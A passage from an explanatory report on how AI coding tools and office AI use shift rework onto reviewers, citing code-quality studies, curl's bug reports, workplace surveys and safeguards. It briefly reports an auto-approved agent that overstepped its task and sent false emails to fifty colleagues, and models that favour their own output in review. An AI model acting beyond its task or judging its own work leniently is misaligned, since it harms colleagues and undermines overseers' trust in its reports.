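Technical debt means shortcuts in code that save time now and make later changes slower or riskier. To test whether it slowed the projects, He and colleagues used another statistical model to relate the state of a project's code in one month to its output in the next. With other factors held constant, doubling a project's complexity reduced the lines it added by 64.5%, and doubling its warnings reduced them by 50.3%. This supports a version of the rework cycle in which writing code quickly leaves a larger, more awkward program that slows later writing.

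But the debt they measured was too small to explain why the gain disappeared. According to the model, complexity would have to rise to 3.28 times its earlier level, or warnings to 4.94 times theirs, to cancel Cursor's effect. Complexity rose to only about 1.4 times its earlier level. He and colleagues suggest that the gain also disappeared because many developers tried Cursor with enthusiasm, became frustrated and used it less. They could not test this, because the file stays in the project even if nobody opens Cursor again.

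The model also helps separate the effect of writing more code from the effect of writing worse code. Growth in project size accounted for most of the increase in warnings and complexity, so projects using Cursor may have had no more warnings than other projects that grew equally fast. Complexity was still 9% higher than growth alone would predict, which is some evidence that the code itself was harder to follow.

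The paper's discussion also mentions a 25% increase in complexity, which matches neither the 41% nor the 9%. The figure seems to be left over from an earlier version of the paper, which put the average increase at 25.1%. An alternative method in the appendix gives a similar result, 26%.

A third method showed no significant change in warnings or complexity, but it could easily have missed a real effect because it analysed each month's adopters separately, often in groups of fewer than 100 projects. All three methods showed an increase in lines added. The evidence is therefore stronger for a burst of output than for lasting damage, and He and colleagues advise caution about their quality results.

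The tools have also changed a lot. Cursor made its agent mode the default only in February 2025, a month before the last projects in the study adopted it.

### Problems that stay in the code

Project averages cannot show which lines an AI tool wrote. In *Debt Behind the AI Boom*, Liu, Widyasari and colleagues (2026) looked at individual commits instead. Many coding tools leave a signature, such as a bot's account name or a line listing Claude as co-author. The researchers used these signatures to identify 302,579 commits by five AI tools in 6,299 GitHub projects. They missed AI-written code without a signature, and some of the commits they identified probably contained human edits too.

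They ran static analysis on each changed file before and after the commit, and counted only new problems on lines the commit had changed. They found 484,366 issues:

| Type | Share of issues | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Code smells | 89.3% | Code that catches every possible error and hides it |
| Correctness issues | 6.0% | A reference to a variable that does not exist |
| Security issues | 4.7% | A file path that an attacker could manipulate |

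A code smell makes a program harder to understand or change but does not necessarily break it. Only 9.1% of the commits introduced issues the analysis could detect, but those commits introduced an average of 17.5 issues each.

In ArchiveBox, a tool for saving web pages, Claude added code that hid errors, and somebody fixed it within hours. Other issues lasted longer. The coding agent Devin added a reference to a nonexistent variable to Firecrawl, a tool for extracting text from websites. The program would fail whenever it reached that line, but the maintainer didn't fix it for 42 days. In December 2024, Devin wrote a website request with no time limit in another project, so the program could wait forever for an answer. That code was still there when the researchers checked.

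Overall, 22.7% of the trackable issues remained in the latest version of the project. The share was 21.3% for issues less than three months old and 22.8% for those more than nine months old. If developers had been steadily working through old issues, the share for older issues should have been lower. Developers seem to fix many issues early and leave most of the rest unfixed, although the two groups come from different periods and may differ in other ways.

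The same commits from AI tools also removed 439,817 code smells, slightly more than they introduced. But they introduced about 1.5 times as many security issues as they fixed, and more correctness issues than they removed.

The study had no comparison group of human-written code, so it cannot show that AI leaves more technical debt behind than people do. Code smells in human-written code can also last for years. Many of the issues may never create extra work, since an unused variable can remain in a program harmlessly. In a manual check of 99 issues flagged by the automatic analysis, about 14% were not real problems.

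### How long agent-written code lasts

If code from AI agents contains more defects, developers should have to change it sooner. Several studies from 2026 tracked merged code to test this, and their results differed.

Popescu, Gros and colleagues (2026) collected about 110,000 pull requests from the summer of 2025 for *Investigating Autonomous Agent Contributions in the Wild*. They sampled 1,560 merged commits from each of five agents and the same number from people. After three days, one week and three weeks, the human commits were more likely to have every added line still in place. The differences were small, and the measure may be unfair to agents because most agents' pull requests were larger than people's, and a commit that adds more lines has more chances to lose one.

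*Will It Survive?* (Rahman, Begoug and Shihab, 2026) tracked each line of code for at least five months and compared agents' lines with people's in the same projects. Developers modified agents' lines at a 17% lower rate than people's when each pull request counted equally. The difference came mainly from Copilot and Codex, while Devin's code lasted about as long as human code.

When every line counted equally instead, there was no significant difference. Rahman and colleagues show why this choice matters with an invented project of 100 pull requests. One adds 10,000 lines, which somebody reformats a week later. The other 99 add ten lines each, and nobody changes them again. The share of code that changed is 91% if every line counts equally, but 1% if every pull request does.

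Long-lasting code is not necessarily good. Developers may leave it alone because it works, because nobody uses it, or because nobody understands it well enough to change it. They also change good code to add features, so the reasons for changes matter more than their number.

*Do These Violent Delights Have Violent Ends?* (Xia and Miller, 2026) examined why developers later changed merged code in 182 projects from May 2025 to May 2026. Developers changed agents' code about as often as people's, but within 180 days of merging, bug fixes had changed 4.0% of agents' lines and 2.7% of people's. After adjusting for project and file type, the researchers estimated that agents' code received corrective changes at a 49% higher rate than people's (confidence interval 5% to 112%). This suggests a higher defect rate, although most lines in both groups needed no bug fix.

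Their monthly figures are the closest test of the rework cycle. When agents' share of a project's code was ten percentage points higher at the end of one month, the odds that a commit in the next month was a repair were about 8% higher. If 20% of commits were normally repairs, that would raise the share to about 21%. The pattern also held for commits by human developers alone. This is a correlation, and a fast-growing project may both use agents more and need more repairs for other reasons.

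Projects that merged more pull requests without review also tended to modify agent-written code more, relative to human-written code. Each additional ten percentage points of unreviewed pull requests was associated with about 6% more such modifications, though this result was barely statistically significant.

#### Why the studies disagree

In *Revisiting the Survival of Agent-Attributed Code*, Rahman, Begoug and Shihab (2026) reanalysed the code from their earlier study in 88 ways. Developers did not change code from Copilot and other supervised agents sooner than human-written code, except when the researchers counted blocks of adjacent lines and tracked them by line number.

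The result for Devin depended on whether the researchers treated each line of code as independent evidence. When they did, 15 of 22 analyses across projects showed that developers changed Devin's code sooner. But one commit often changes hundreds of lines in a project, so those lines are closer to one piece of evidence than to hundreds. When the researchers allowed for this, only 3 of the 22 analyses showed a difference, about as many as chance would produce.

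They also repeated Xia and Miller's analysis on their own data. They again found no overall difference, but whether agents' code appeared to need more bug fixes depended on how they sorted commits by purpose. Sorting by keywords matched human judgement poorly, while AI models agreed with people about as well as people agreed with each other. Xia and Miller had used rules for clear cases and an AI model for the rest, and when they checked 100 commits, the labels closely matched a human reader's. The higher rate of bug fixes is therefore plausible but not settled.

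These studies mostly concern accepted code that people could later repair, but agents increasingly build on their own earlier work. *Do Modifications Made by Coding Agents Make Subsequent Software Maintenance Harder?* (2026) uses 100 sequences of three maintenance tasks from 50 real Python projects to compare agents that continue from an agent's earlier changes with agents that continue from human developers' changes. Two-thirds of the agent-built starting points already failed earlier tests. An agent that starts from one of these inherits undiscovered rework and may fail at the new task even if the rest of the code is easy to change.

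### Handing AI-assisted code to another developer

Static-analysis warnings and bug-fix counts are indirect evidence of slower work. In *Echoes of AI*, Borg, Hewett and colleagues (2025) measured directly how long later changes took, in an experiment with 151 participants, 95% of them professional developers. In the first phase, some participants added a feature to a Java web application with AI assistance and others without it. In the second phase, new participants each received one of these programs at random and had to extend it without AI.

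The developers who received AI-assisted code took about as long as those who received code written without AI. Neither completion time nor the quality of the finished code showed a statistically significant difference. In the first phase, the median completion time had been 30.7% lower with AI, and there was no sign that this saving slowed the next developer.

This is the strongest evidence against the claim that AI-assisted code is always harder to maintain. Because the second phase was randomised, better developers were not systematically given better code to work on. The time saving in the first phase is less certain, because the researchers assigned people to use AI partly according to their habits and preferences.

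The experiment also does not rule out problems that build up slowly, because each program changed hands only once, after one new feature. It did not test a codebase that has doubled in size over a year or that nobody on the team fully understands, and Borg and colleagues name excess code and declining understanding as risks for future studies. The experiment took place in late 2024, mostly before coding agents. Many participants took breaks, so the researchers often had to rely on participants' estimates of how long they had worked. The lead author works for CodeScene, which sells the code-quality measure used in the study, though the main result about time does not depend on that measure.

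For *Technical Debt Risks in AI-Assisted Software Development*, Jahan, Alam and colleagues (2026) surveyed 137 software professionals in Bangladesh. Respondents said AI helped them tidy and test code but also created rework when it lacked knowledge of the project. The most common concern, shared by 73%, was that AI might harm collaboration, learning or skills. The survey covered possible harms, so it does not show how often they occur.

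### DORA's findings on throughput and instability

Unlike most studies of code, DORA's annual surveys cover whole teams and measure delivery to users. In its 2024 report, DORA estimated that a 25% increase in AI adoption was associated with a 1.5% fall in delivery throughput and a 7.2% fall in delivery stability. Delivery is less stable when more deployments fail or need unplanned fixes. DORA suggested that AI might be encouraging people to make larger changes, which are riskier to release.

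The result for throughput reversed in the 2025 survey, which had nearly 5,000 respondents. Teams that used more AI now delivered more, but their delivery was still less stable. Improvements in the tools or teams' extra year of learning to use them could explain the change in throughput, but the surveys cannot separate the two.

The 2025 pattern fits what the rework cycle predicts when a tool speeds up production more than checking. But the surveys rely on people's reports about their own teams, and each covers a single period. Teams with unstable software may also turn to AI because they have so much to fix. The results do not show whether the benefit of the extra work delivered to users outweighed the harm from the extra failures.

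### What the vendors measure

Several companies that sell software-development tools have published figures from their customers' records. These datasets are large, but the companies choose what to measure, and they benefit when customers worry about problems their products track or prevent.

GitClear, which sells code-analysis software, analysed about 153 million changed lines from 2020 to 2023 and reported that churn was rising as AI assistants spread. Rahman and colleagues describe this measure as the share of lines that developers revert or update less than two weeks after writing them. GitClear did not compare AI-written lines with human ones, so the increase could have had other causes.

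Churn is also a loose measure of rework. If a programmer writes 100 lines on Monday and improves 20 of them on Thursday, churn is 20%, even if nothing was wrong. If the programmer finds a serious defect three weeks later, the repair does not count. Churn can therefore rise when people work in shorter steps and fall when they take longer to notice mistakes.

Faros AI, which sells software for tracking engineering teams, published figures in 2025 from more than 10,000 developers. On teams with high AI adoption, developers completed 21% more tasks and merged 98% more pull requests, and reviews took 91% longer. Faros also associated AI adoption with 9% more bugs per developer.

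Output rose faster than bugs did, so that last figure doesn't necessarily mean quality declined. If both figures describe the same teams, bugs fell by about 10% per completed task and about 45% per pull request, though users would still encounter more bugs in total.

CircleCI runs automatic builds and tests for software teams. In its 2026 report, average throughput, meaning the number of these runs, rose by 59% in a year. Only about 71% of runs on main branches, which hold the shared version of a team's code, succeeded. A failed run takes time to investigate, but it does not show that a defect was released, because a test may have caught the defect first or the test itself may have been unreliable. More runs also do not necessarily mean more finished software, since a team may run the process again after each repair.

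### The CrowdStrike outage

On 19 July 2024, the security company CrowdStrike sent its customers an update that crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers, by Microsoft's estimate. Airlines cancelled thousands of flights, and hospitals postponed appointments. CrowdStrike published an analysis of the cause the following month. The incident did not involve AI-written code, but it shows how a defect can pass several checks and stay hidden for months.

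CrowdStrike's software detects attacks using templates that the company fills in with new rules. In February 2024 it released a template with 21 fields, but the program that read the rules supplied only 20 values. The mismatch did no harm for months because every rule accepted any value in the last field. The July update contained the first rule that needed a specific value there. The program tried to read a 21st value that did not exist, and Windows crashed.

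CrowdStrike's automatic check for new rules wrongly assumed that the program would supply 21 values, so it passed the update and would have passed it again if rerun. The company had also tested the template, but only with rules that accepted any value in the last field.

To respond quickly to new attacks, CrowdStrike sent these rules to all customers at once, which made the damage worse. It released changes to the main program more gradually, and customers could delay them. If it had sent the July update to a small group first, the crashes would have revealed the defect while few computers were affected.

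CrowdStrike withdrew the update after 78 minutes, which would appear in a count of reverts as one quick repair. But many of the crashed computers could not stay on long enough to download the corrected version. Technicians had to restart them in a special mode and delete the faulty file by hand, often one machine at a time. It took about ten days for 99% of the affected systems to come back online.

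## Who does the repair work

After the CrowdStrike outage, technicians employed by the company's customers did much of the repair work. Similarly, on a smaller scale, someone who sends unchecked work made with AI tools may save time but leave a colleague, reviewer or customer to deal with the mistakes. Economists call a burden that one person's choice places on others an externality.

### An hour saved, an hour and a half imposed

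In an invented example, ten colleagues each write one report a week with an AI tool. Each person relies on three of the others' reports, and each report has three readers. Checking a draft takes its author an hour and catches every defect. If the author skips the check, the report has a 50% chance of containing a defect, which takes each of the three readers an hour to sort out.

An author who skips the check saves an hour but adds an average of an hour and a half of work for the readers (0.5 × 3). If all ten skip it, each saves an hour a week and loses an hour and a half to other people's mistakes. They would all be better off if everyone checked. But an author who starts checking alone spends an extra hour and still has to deal with everyone else's mistakes.

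If checking a report takes an hour and prevents an hour and a half of repair work, an author who thinks only of their own time will check only if at least two-thirds of that burden comes back to them. In a real office, some of it does, because readers complain or return the report, and a careless author gets a bad reputation. These pressures are weaker when the author is a stranger or has moved to another job. They also don't prevent defects that the author could not have recognised, which is a common problem for novices.

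Skipping the check would save the office time if a defect took each reader only 15 minutes to sort out, because the time lost by readers would then average about 22 minutes.

### Microsoft's projects after Copilot

Open-source projects are a good place to look for this kind of shift because outsiders can propose code, but a small group of experienced developers usually reviews it. *AI-Assisted Programming Decreases the Productivity of Experienced Developers* (Xu, Medappa et al., 2025) studied Microsoft-owned projects before and after GitHub released a limited preview of Copilot in June 2021.

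The preview supported five programming languages, including Python and JavaScript. The researchers compared 1,660 projects written mainly in those languages with 1,095 written mainly in others, such as Java and C++, over the year before the preview and the year after. They attributed any difference in how the two groups changed to Copilot, which is valid only if both would have changed at the same rate without it. They could not see who used Copilot. They chose Microsoft's projects because its employees were among the few people with access.

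Projects in the supported languages gained 17.7% more lines of code and 4.3% more pull requests. Developers also added 2.4% more follow-up commits to pull requests they had already opened, after adjusting for the number of pull requests. Xu and colleagues treat these commits as rework and as a sign of technical debt. The increase is small, and some follow-up commits may be improvements that no reviewer asked for. Any faults these commits corrected were caught before the code was merged.

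The researchers then divided 1,699 contributors into four groups by how many commits they had made before the preview. The table shows how each group's activity changed relative to developers using the other languages.

| Activity before Copilot | Commits | Pull requests opened | Pull requests reviewed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Least active quarter | +43.5% | +17.7% | +1.0% |
| Second quarter | +11.8% | +7.9% | +1.2% |
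| Third quarter | −3.7% | +3.8% | −0.7% |
| Most active quarter | −19% | +6.7% | +6.5% |

Xu and colleagues conclude that Copilot helped occasional contributors write more code, which left core developers with more to review and less time for their own programming. The evidence is weaker for the effect on core developers than for the effect on occasional contributors. Core developers reviewed code in significantly more projects, but the 6.5% increase in reviewing is not statistically significant at the usual 5% level.

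The sizes of the changes don't fit the explanation well either. The researchers estimate that each core developer reviewed about ten more pull requests a year and made 164 fewer commits. These developers had averaged 976 commits a year, so 164 is about two months' worth, and ten extra reviews are unlikely to take that long. Core developers also opened no fewer pull requests, so they may have been combining their work into fewer commits.

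Part of the pattern could be regression to the mean. Some people are in the most active group because they had an unusually busy year, and they tend to do less the next year with or without a new tool. The opposite happens in the least active group. Comparing core developers with equally active developers in the other languages would account for this, but the researchers' model has no separate term for the change among those equally active developers.

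The tool is also very old. A current agent can write a whole pull request, so reviewers could receive much more code, as they did at the company where the load per reviewer doubled. But the code may need fewer corrections.

### False alarms at curl

The maintainers of curl, a free program for transferring data, have described a clearer case. The program has roughly thirty billion installations in phones, cars, televisions and servers. Its founder, Daniel Stenberg, still leads its development and writes about it on his blog.

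In 2019 the project started a bug bounty, which paid outsiders for reporting security vulnerabilities. It paid over $100,000 for 87 confirmed vulnerabilities, or about $1,150 each. For years, more than 15% of reports were real, but in 2025 the share fell below 5%. When Stenberg announced the end of the bounty, he blamed the drop partly on AI-written reports and partly on people whom AI had misled in ways that were harder to spot.

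Reporters had little to lose by submitting made-up reports, because AI made them quick to write. If 5% of reports earned $1,150, the average report was worth about $57, though a made-up one was presumably worth less. Stenberg's *Death by a thousand slops* (2025), on daniel.haxx.se, describes the work that reports created for curl's seven-person security team. Each report occupied three or four members for 30 minutes to three hours each, or 1.5 to 12 hours in total. Eight reports had arrived in the previous week, and some members had only about three hours a week for curl.

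As accuracy fell, each real vulnerability took much longer to find. When 15% of reports are real, the team has to read about seven to find one, which takes at least ten hours. When 5% are real, it has to read twenty, which takes at least thirty hours.

Stenberg tried to shift some of the burden to the people sending reports. According to LWN, a news site about Linux and free software, he asked them to declare whether they had used AI, but after three or four reports people stopped admitting it. Banned users could open new accounts, and public shaming helped only a little. The project stopped paying for reports at the end of January 2026.

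curl's experience was not typical at that point. HackerOne, the company that hosted the bounty, found that reports to comparable projects such as Ruby and Rails had stayed mostly flat or fallen slightly.

### Accurate reports and more repairs

By April the false alarms had nearly stopped, but the team had more work than before. Stenberg's *High-Quality Chaos* (2026) reports that submissions arrived at about twice the 2025 rate, nearly all of them involved AI, and 15 to 16% were confirmed vulnerabilities. If twice as many reports arrive and three times the share are confirmed, the team has about six times as many vulnerabilities to repair.

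Ending the payments may have discouraged bad reports, but it can't be the whole explanation. AI models were improving at the same time, and maintainers of more than two dozen other projects, including Firefox and the Linux kernel, told Stenberg they were seeing similar trends.

A real vulnerability takes more work than a false one because someone has to confirm it, repair it, work out which versions it affects and write a public explanation. In *The pressure* (May 2026), Stenberg wrote that more than one report a day was arriving and that he was working longer hours than ever. His wife had raised concerns about his hours for the first time. He called for more of the companies that rely on curl to buy support contracts, which pay for developers' time.

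The project then refused all vulnerability reports throughout July. The maintainers rested and returned to neglected features, and they knew of no emergency during the pause. Paying customers kept their support, but no new company bought a support contract, so the threat of a month without repairs did not persuade any more commercial users to share the cost. Stenberg took the lack of new contracts to mean that these users were not worried.

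Reports kept coming after the summer. From 26 October, the project required people to report low- and medium-severity vulnerabilities in public, so that anyone could help assess and fix them. "We aim to not drown," Stenberg wrote. Attackers can now read about these vulnerabilities before a fixed version is available, which moves some of the risk from the maintainers to curl's users.

The maintainers do not want the reports to stop, because many are useful. Stenberg estimated in May that AI scanning tools had led to 200 to 300 bug fixes in eight to ten months, and probably a dozen or more confirmed vulnerabilities. In September, an Anthropic employee using the company's new scanner found one of curl's worst faults in years. Under rare conditions, it let a malicious server run its own code on the computer of someone uploading a file.

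A later batch from the same scanner was less valuable. In early November it sent 45 claimed vulnerabilities at once. The maintainers' first verdicts were:

- Five were vulnerabilities, all of low severity.
- 36 were ordinary bugs.
- Three were not bugs at all.
- One was wrong, and its suggested repair would have created the vulnerability it warned about.

So 41 of the 45 identified a real problem, and 11 of those problems were still unrepaired when Stenberg wrote about them. Many concerned unusual situations that no user had reported. The scanner often suggested a repair, but a person usually had to work through a long report and write the final version.

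In 2025 the curl team spent its time checking reports that were mostly false. In 2026 it spent much more time repairing genuine defects, many of which had escaped earlier checks without any help from AI. The extra repairs make curl safer, so they are not evidence that its code got worse. In both periods, AI made reports much quicker to produce, and a small team had to deal with them.

### "Workslop" in offices

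In offices, the best-known evidence comes from people who receive poor work. In *AI-Generated "Workslop" Is Destroying Productivity*, Niederhoffer, Kellerman and colleagues (2025) gave the name "workslop" to AI-generated work that looks good but lacks the substance to move a task forward. The article draws on an online survey of 1,150 full-time US desk workers by the coaching company BetterUp and Stanford University's Social Media Lab in August and September 2025.

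About 40% of respondents said they had received workslop in the past month, and respondents estimated that 15.4% of the work content they received was workslop. The Decoder's *AI-generated "workslop" is costing companies millions and hurting team morale, study finds* reports that 40% of it came from coworkers at the same level and 18% came to managers from their staff. Recipients estimated that each case took just under two hours to deal with.

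From those estimates and respondents' salaries, the researchers calculated a cost of $186 a month per employee, or more than $9 million a year for a company of 10,000. These two figures agree only if the $186 applies to the roughly 41% of employees who receive workslop, since applying it to everyone would bring the total to about $22 million. The average across all employees is therefore about $76 a month.

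Most of the time recipients spend fixing workslop is work the sender would otherwise have done. BetterUp gives an average of 111 minutes per case, and the sender would have needed about 91 minutes to do the same work. The company loses the other 20 minutes plus the time the sender spent on the poor version, but the recipient loses all 111, which may explain why people resent workslop so much.

The survey has other weaknesses. Recipients had to judge whether work was poor and whether AI had produced it, and they could have been wrong about either. The figures do not show how much time poor work took before AI, and Axios' *AI "workslop" sabotages productivity, study finds* (2025) points out that bad memos and slides are nothing new. People may also remember the most annoying cases best. BetterUp also has a commercial interest in the results, which its page *Workslop is the new busywork. And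 it's costing millions* presents alongside a promotion for the company's coaching platform.

In *Why People Create AI "Workslop"*, some of the same researchers (Niederhoffer, Robichaux and Hancock, 2026) later looked at the senders. They blame poor management more than the technology and describe growing pressure on employees to use AI. A manager who rewards people for using AI but does not count the time their colleagues spend on repairs creates the same incentive as in the invented office.

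### Workday's 40%

The research firm Hanover Research surveyed 3,200 full-time employees for Workday (2026), which sells personnel and finance software with AI features. The survey took place in November 2025 and covered North America, Europe, the Middle East, Africa and the Asia-Pacific region. All respondents worked for organisations with annual revenue of at least $100 million.

According to TechDefused's *Workday study finds AI time savings eroded by rework and verification*, 85% of employees said AI saved them between one and seven hours a week, but Workday found that nearly 40% of the time saved was lost to rework. Pavese's *Stop Chasing AI Speed* puts the loss at roughly 37%, or a week and a half a year for a highly engaged employee. At that rate, someone who saves ten hours still comes out 6.3 hours ahead, so the survey shows a net gain on average.

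Workday also uses "rework" more broadly than usual. BetaNews' *Almost 40 percent of AI time savings lost to fixing low-quality output* explains that the term covers verifying output as well as correcting and rewriting it. The 37% in the earlier formula therefore combines time spent checking, which even correct output needs, with time spent repairing the defects found. If careless users started checking more thoroughly, Workday's measure of rework would go up, even though fewer mistakes would reach their colleagues.

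People's estimates of the time AI saves them can also be badly wrong, as they were in METR's first trial. Someone who says AI saves them five hours a week may have already subtracted the time spent checking, in which case taking off another 37% counts that time twice. Only 14% of employees in Workday's survey said they consistently got clear, positive results from AI, so it seems unlikely that nearly everyone reliably saves a lot of time.

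The two surveys' results cannot simply be added together, because Workday mainly asked people about correcting AI output, while BetterUp asked about poor work from others. Neither survey followed the same document from sender to recipient. The best way to measure how much work moves between people would be to record how long each author spends on a document and how long each reader then spends understanding and correcting it, with and without AI.

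### When reviewers leave

The strain on reviewers can also lead to more mistakes later. Tate and Yang write that subject experts in the organisations they spoke with were burned out and had low job satisfaction, and that many were leaving. If one of four reviewers resigns and the workload stays the same, the other three each have a third more to check.

Tate and Yang warn that employers may replace these experts with junior colleagues who trust AI output more and approve it faster. That would shorten the queue but let more defects through. They also describe employers cutting junior staff or no longer hiring them, which leaves fewer people to become expert reviewers. A senior manager at a multinational told them the goal was to cut the engineering team to a quarter of its size within 18 months. If output stayed the same, each remaining engineer would be responsible for four times as much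 of it.

Tate and Yang don't report how many reviewers left or why. Reviewers may also leave for better pay or because of job cuts unrelated to AI. An employer could test the warning by comparing resignations and escaped defects in teams whose review load rose sharply with those in similar teams whose load did not.

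## Which safeguards reduce rework

A safeguard can prevent defects, catch more of them, limit unchecked work or make escaped defects easier to repair. In the earlier worked example, a novice using an AI tool needed 213.6 minutes per report once repairs were counted, compared with 162 by hand. The table shows the effect of changing one number in that example at a time.

| Change to the novice's work with the tool | Total minutes per report |
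|---|---|
| None | 213.6 |
| Halve the defect rate, from 0.4 to 0.2 | 116.8 |
| Halve the time an escaped defect takes, from 600 minutes to 300 | 117.6 |
| Double the detection rate, from 0.2 to 0.4 | 167.2 |
| Triple the detection rate, from 0.2 to 0.6 | 120.8 |

Doubling the novice's detection rate helps least because it only reduces the share of defects missed from 80% to 60%. Someone who is bad at checking may therefore gain more from making mistakes easy to undo than from trying harder to find them.

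### Automated tests

An automated test checks a piece of work by running it on a case where the right answer is known. It raises the detection rate, and repeating it after every later change takes almost no effort. The music school's office manager could have set one up without knowing how to program, by running the script on an earlier month's calendar and comparing its invoices with the handmade ones. In a month with as many moved lessons, about 21 invoices would have differed, 18 because of errors in the script and three because of the manager's own mistakes.

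Tests miss problems that the people writing them did not think of. emptysqua.re's *Review measuring AI ability to complete long software tasks* mentions a follow-up study by METR on SWE-bench, a benchmark that uses automated tests to judge AI systems' repairs to real software. The study found that project maintainers would have rejected about half of the AI-written changes that passed. The systems METR tested are now out of date, but the result shows how large the gap can be between passing tests and being good enough to use.

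In *When AI Teammates Meet Code Review*, Nachuma and Zibran (2026) analyzed 33,596 pull requests by coding agents. After they adjusted for the size of the change and the attention it received from reviewers, adding tests had no significant association with whether a project merged it. They also read 60 of the pull requests closely. Of the 30 that projects did not merge, ten involved a disagreement about design, seven were incomplete, and only two were incorrect or failed automatic checks. Merge decisions do not measure later defects, so these results do not show that tests are useless.

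Some teams have AI write the tests too. *When AI writes the code, who reviews it?* (Boonstra, 2026) describes a Google team that made AI-generated tests mandatory. Such tests can catch slips, but they may repeat a misunderstanding. If an AI tool writes code that wrongly charges extra for a moved lesson, it may also write a test that expects the extra charge.

### Smaller changes and limits on unreviewed work

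Smaller changes should raise the detection rate because a reviewer has less to search. They should also reduce repair time because a team can undo one small change without losing much other work. Nachuma and Zibran found that projects were less likely to merge an agent's change if it was larger, even after adjusting for which agent wrote it. This is only indirect evidence about defects, because reviewers may find large changes harder to approve.

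Jellyfish compared the work of 18 of its own developers in the 43 working days before they began using an AI reviewer with their work in the 43 after. Pull requests per developer rose from 11.4 to 23.9, while the average pull request shrank from 1,481 lines to 268. Bugs per developer fell from 2.7 to 2.2.

The developers may have had fewer bugs because they wrote less code, rather than because of small changes or AI review. Multiplying the number of pull requests by their size gives about 16,900 lines per developer before and 6,400 after. Bugs per pull request fell by about 60%, but bugs per line roughly doubled. Jellyfish also gives the same two pull request sizes for a comparison of users and non-users nine months later, so one pair of figures may be a mistake. Without random assignment or consistent figures for size, the data cannot show which change reduced the bugs.

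Splitting up a change after writing it can create new problems. Boonstra's team divided a very large pull request, but the first part needed the second, which needed the third, which was waiting for a reviewer in another time zone. By the end of the week, the shared code was broken and nobody could test the whole feature. Small changes are easier to handle when each one works on its own, and someone has to plan for that before the agent starts writing.

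Limiting unreviewed work keeps the queue from growing indefinitely. The earlier team receives 12 changes a day and can review 10. Without a limit, 40 changes are waiting after 20 working days, and a new one waits four days. If the team caps the queue at 20, the delay stays at about two days, and the team still finishes 10 changes a day. Programmers who cannot submit new changes can help with reviews, which would raise output.

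This argument is based on arithmetic. Programmers could get around the limit by combining several changes into one. The team could limit lines of code instead, although ten difficult lines may take longer to review than a hundred simple ones.

### Stopping early and undoing mistakes

A stop rule defines in advance when work must halt, as in Toyota's jidoka. An AI agent, for example, might have to stop after three failed repair attempts or before sending anything outside the company.

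Boonstra describes an agent with automatic approval that was supposed to create a button for a web page. It also clicked the button and connected to an old email system that had no safeguards, and fifty colleagues received false emails. Her team then introduced software that checks permissions before an agent uses any tool, and replaced names and email addresses in templates with placeholders. This is one incident described by an employee of a company that sells such tools, and she doesn't give figures for how often mistakes happened before and after these changes.

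Asking for approval too often can weaken the safeguard. Boonstra describes "approval fatigue", in which developers facing a constant stream of small requests begin to click "Approve" by reflex. It therefore makes sense to require human approval only for actions that are hard to undo, and to let the agent change a draft without asking.

Releasing work in stages also limits the number of people a defect can reach. This works best for obvious failures such as CrowdStrike's crashes. The music school's mistake was much harder to notice, and only one of the eighteen affected families complained in the original story. Had the manager sent only 50 invoices at first, about three would have been wrong. If each affected family had a one-in-eighteen chance of complaining, the chance of a complaint from that first batch would have been only about 16%.

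Making an action easy to reverse saves little repair time if reversing it doesn't undo the consequences, such as payments families have already made on incorrect invoices. A delay between creating invoices and sending them would help more, if somebody used that time to check them.

Repairs can cause damage too. Linford (2026) reports in *Patching AI-found flaws becomes the new bottleneck* that bank executives and the US National Security Agency privately told Congress that rushed fixes for flaws found by AI had caused recent outages. The formula for total time assumed that every repair succeeds. If one repair attempt in five fails, the average defect needs 1.25 attempts, not counting any harm from the failed ones.

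### Matching permissions to expertise

An organisation can let anyone use an AI tool to produce drafts but restrict who may put them into use. The office manager could approve invoices, since checking them requires knowledge of the school's billing rules, and a programmer could approve any change that lets the script take money from families' accounts. This safeguard mainly helps catch more mistakes, because the person approving each draft knows enough to recognise them.

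Job titles are a poor basis for these permissions. In the study by Latif and colleagues, developers' understanding of AI-assisted code was not associated with seniority, so a senior engineer new to a project may be the wrong person to approve a change. Sending every decision to the same two people could also create another queue.

Tighter permissions can limit harm even when nobody notices a mistake. For example, a company might give a beginner's agent a copy of its data and no access to the original. The agent could still produce just as many wrong analyses, but it couldn't delete a customer's records.

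### Having AI review AI work

AI reviewers are quick and can greatly increase checking capacity. At Jellyfish, the AI reviewer typically responded in 12 minutes. The important measures of an AI reviewer are its detection rate and its false-alarm rate, which is the share of sound items it wrongly flags.

A reviewer's detection rate depends on the type of fault and on how the reviewer checks for it. In the study by Mousavi and colleagues, Copilot's security review corrected 93% of the faulty encryption settings but only 42% of the missing server checks. In Lijo's test, an AI reviewer's detection rate ranged from zero to 100%, depending on how many lines of the original documents it could look up.

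False-alarm rates are harder to work out. Of the 45 vulnerabilities that Anthropic's scanner reported to curl, the maintainers at first rejected 9% outright and judged another 80% to be ordinary bugs. These are shares of the alarms, and calculating a false-alarm rate would also require knowing how much sound code the scanner did not flag. At Jellyfish, 80% of the thumbs-up or thumbs-down reactions to the AI reviewer's comments were positive, but about three-quarters of the comments got no reaction.

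#### Errors that writer and reviewer share

Suppose an AI tool makes a mistake in 10 of every 100 reports, and an AI reviewer catches 80% of the faulty ones, leaving two. A second reviewer with the same detection rate would reduce that to an average of 0.4, provided the two reviewers' misses were independent.

Now suppose half of the mistakes come from a misunderstanding that all three systems share, and each reviewer catches only 10% of those. One reviewer leaves 5.5 faulty reports and two leave about 4.3. The second reviewer catches few of the remaining mistakes because it mostly misses what the first one missed.

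Shared errors are common among both people and AI models. In 1986 the computer scientists John Knight and Nancy Leveson had 27 students write programs separately from the same specification and ran each program a million times. The programs failed on the same inputs far more often than they would have if their faults were independent. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, a 2025 study of more than 350 models, found that on one set of test questions, two models that were both wrong gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. More accurate models had highly correlated errors even when they came from different companies.

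An AI reviewer can also repeat the AI writer's errors when both work from the same instructions. If the instructions don't say that moving a lesson is free, the reviewer has no basis for flagging an invoice that charges for it. Users often start a new agent for the review so that the writer's earlier reasoning doesn't influence it, but the new agent still lacks the rule. Giving it some old handmade invoices might supply the rule.

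Reviewers can also favour work like their own. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested six models on tasks from the research group Epoch AI and found that they preferred their own output to better human work. A manager who asks a model to choose between its own draft and a colleague's may therefore get the worse one. The study compared whole pieces of work, so a model with this preference may still be good at finding a wrong figure or a broken link.

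AI review is most useful for faults that the reviewer can check against something outside the draft, such as a source document or the result of running a program. One model's judgment that another model's argument is convincing is weaker evidence that the argument is sound.

### Proofs that a computer can check

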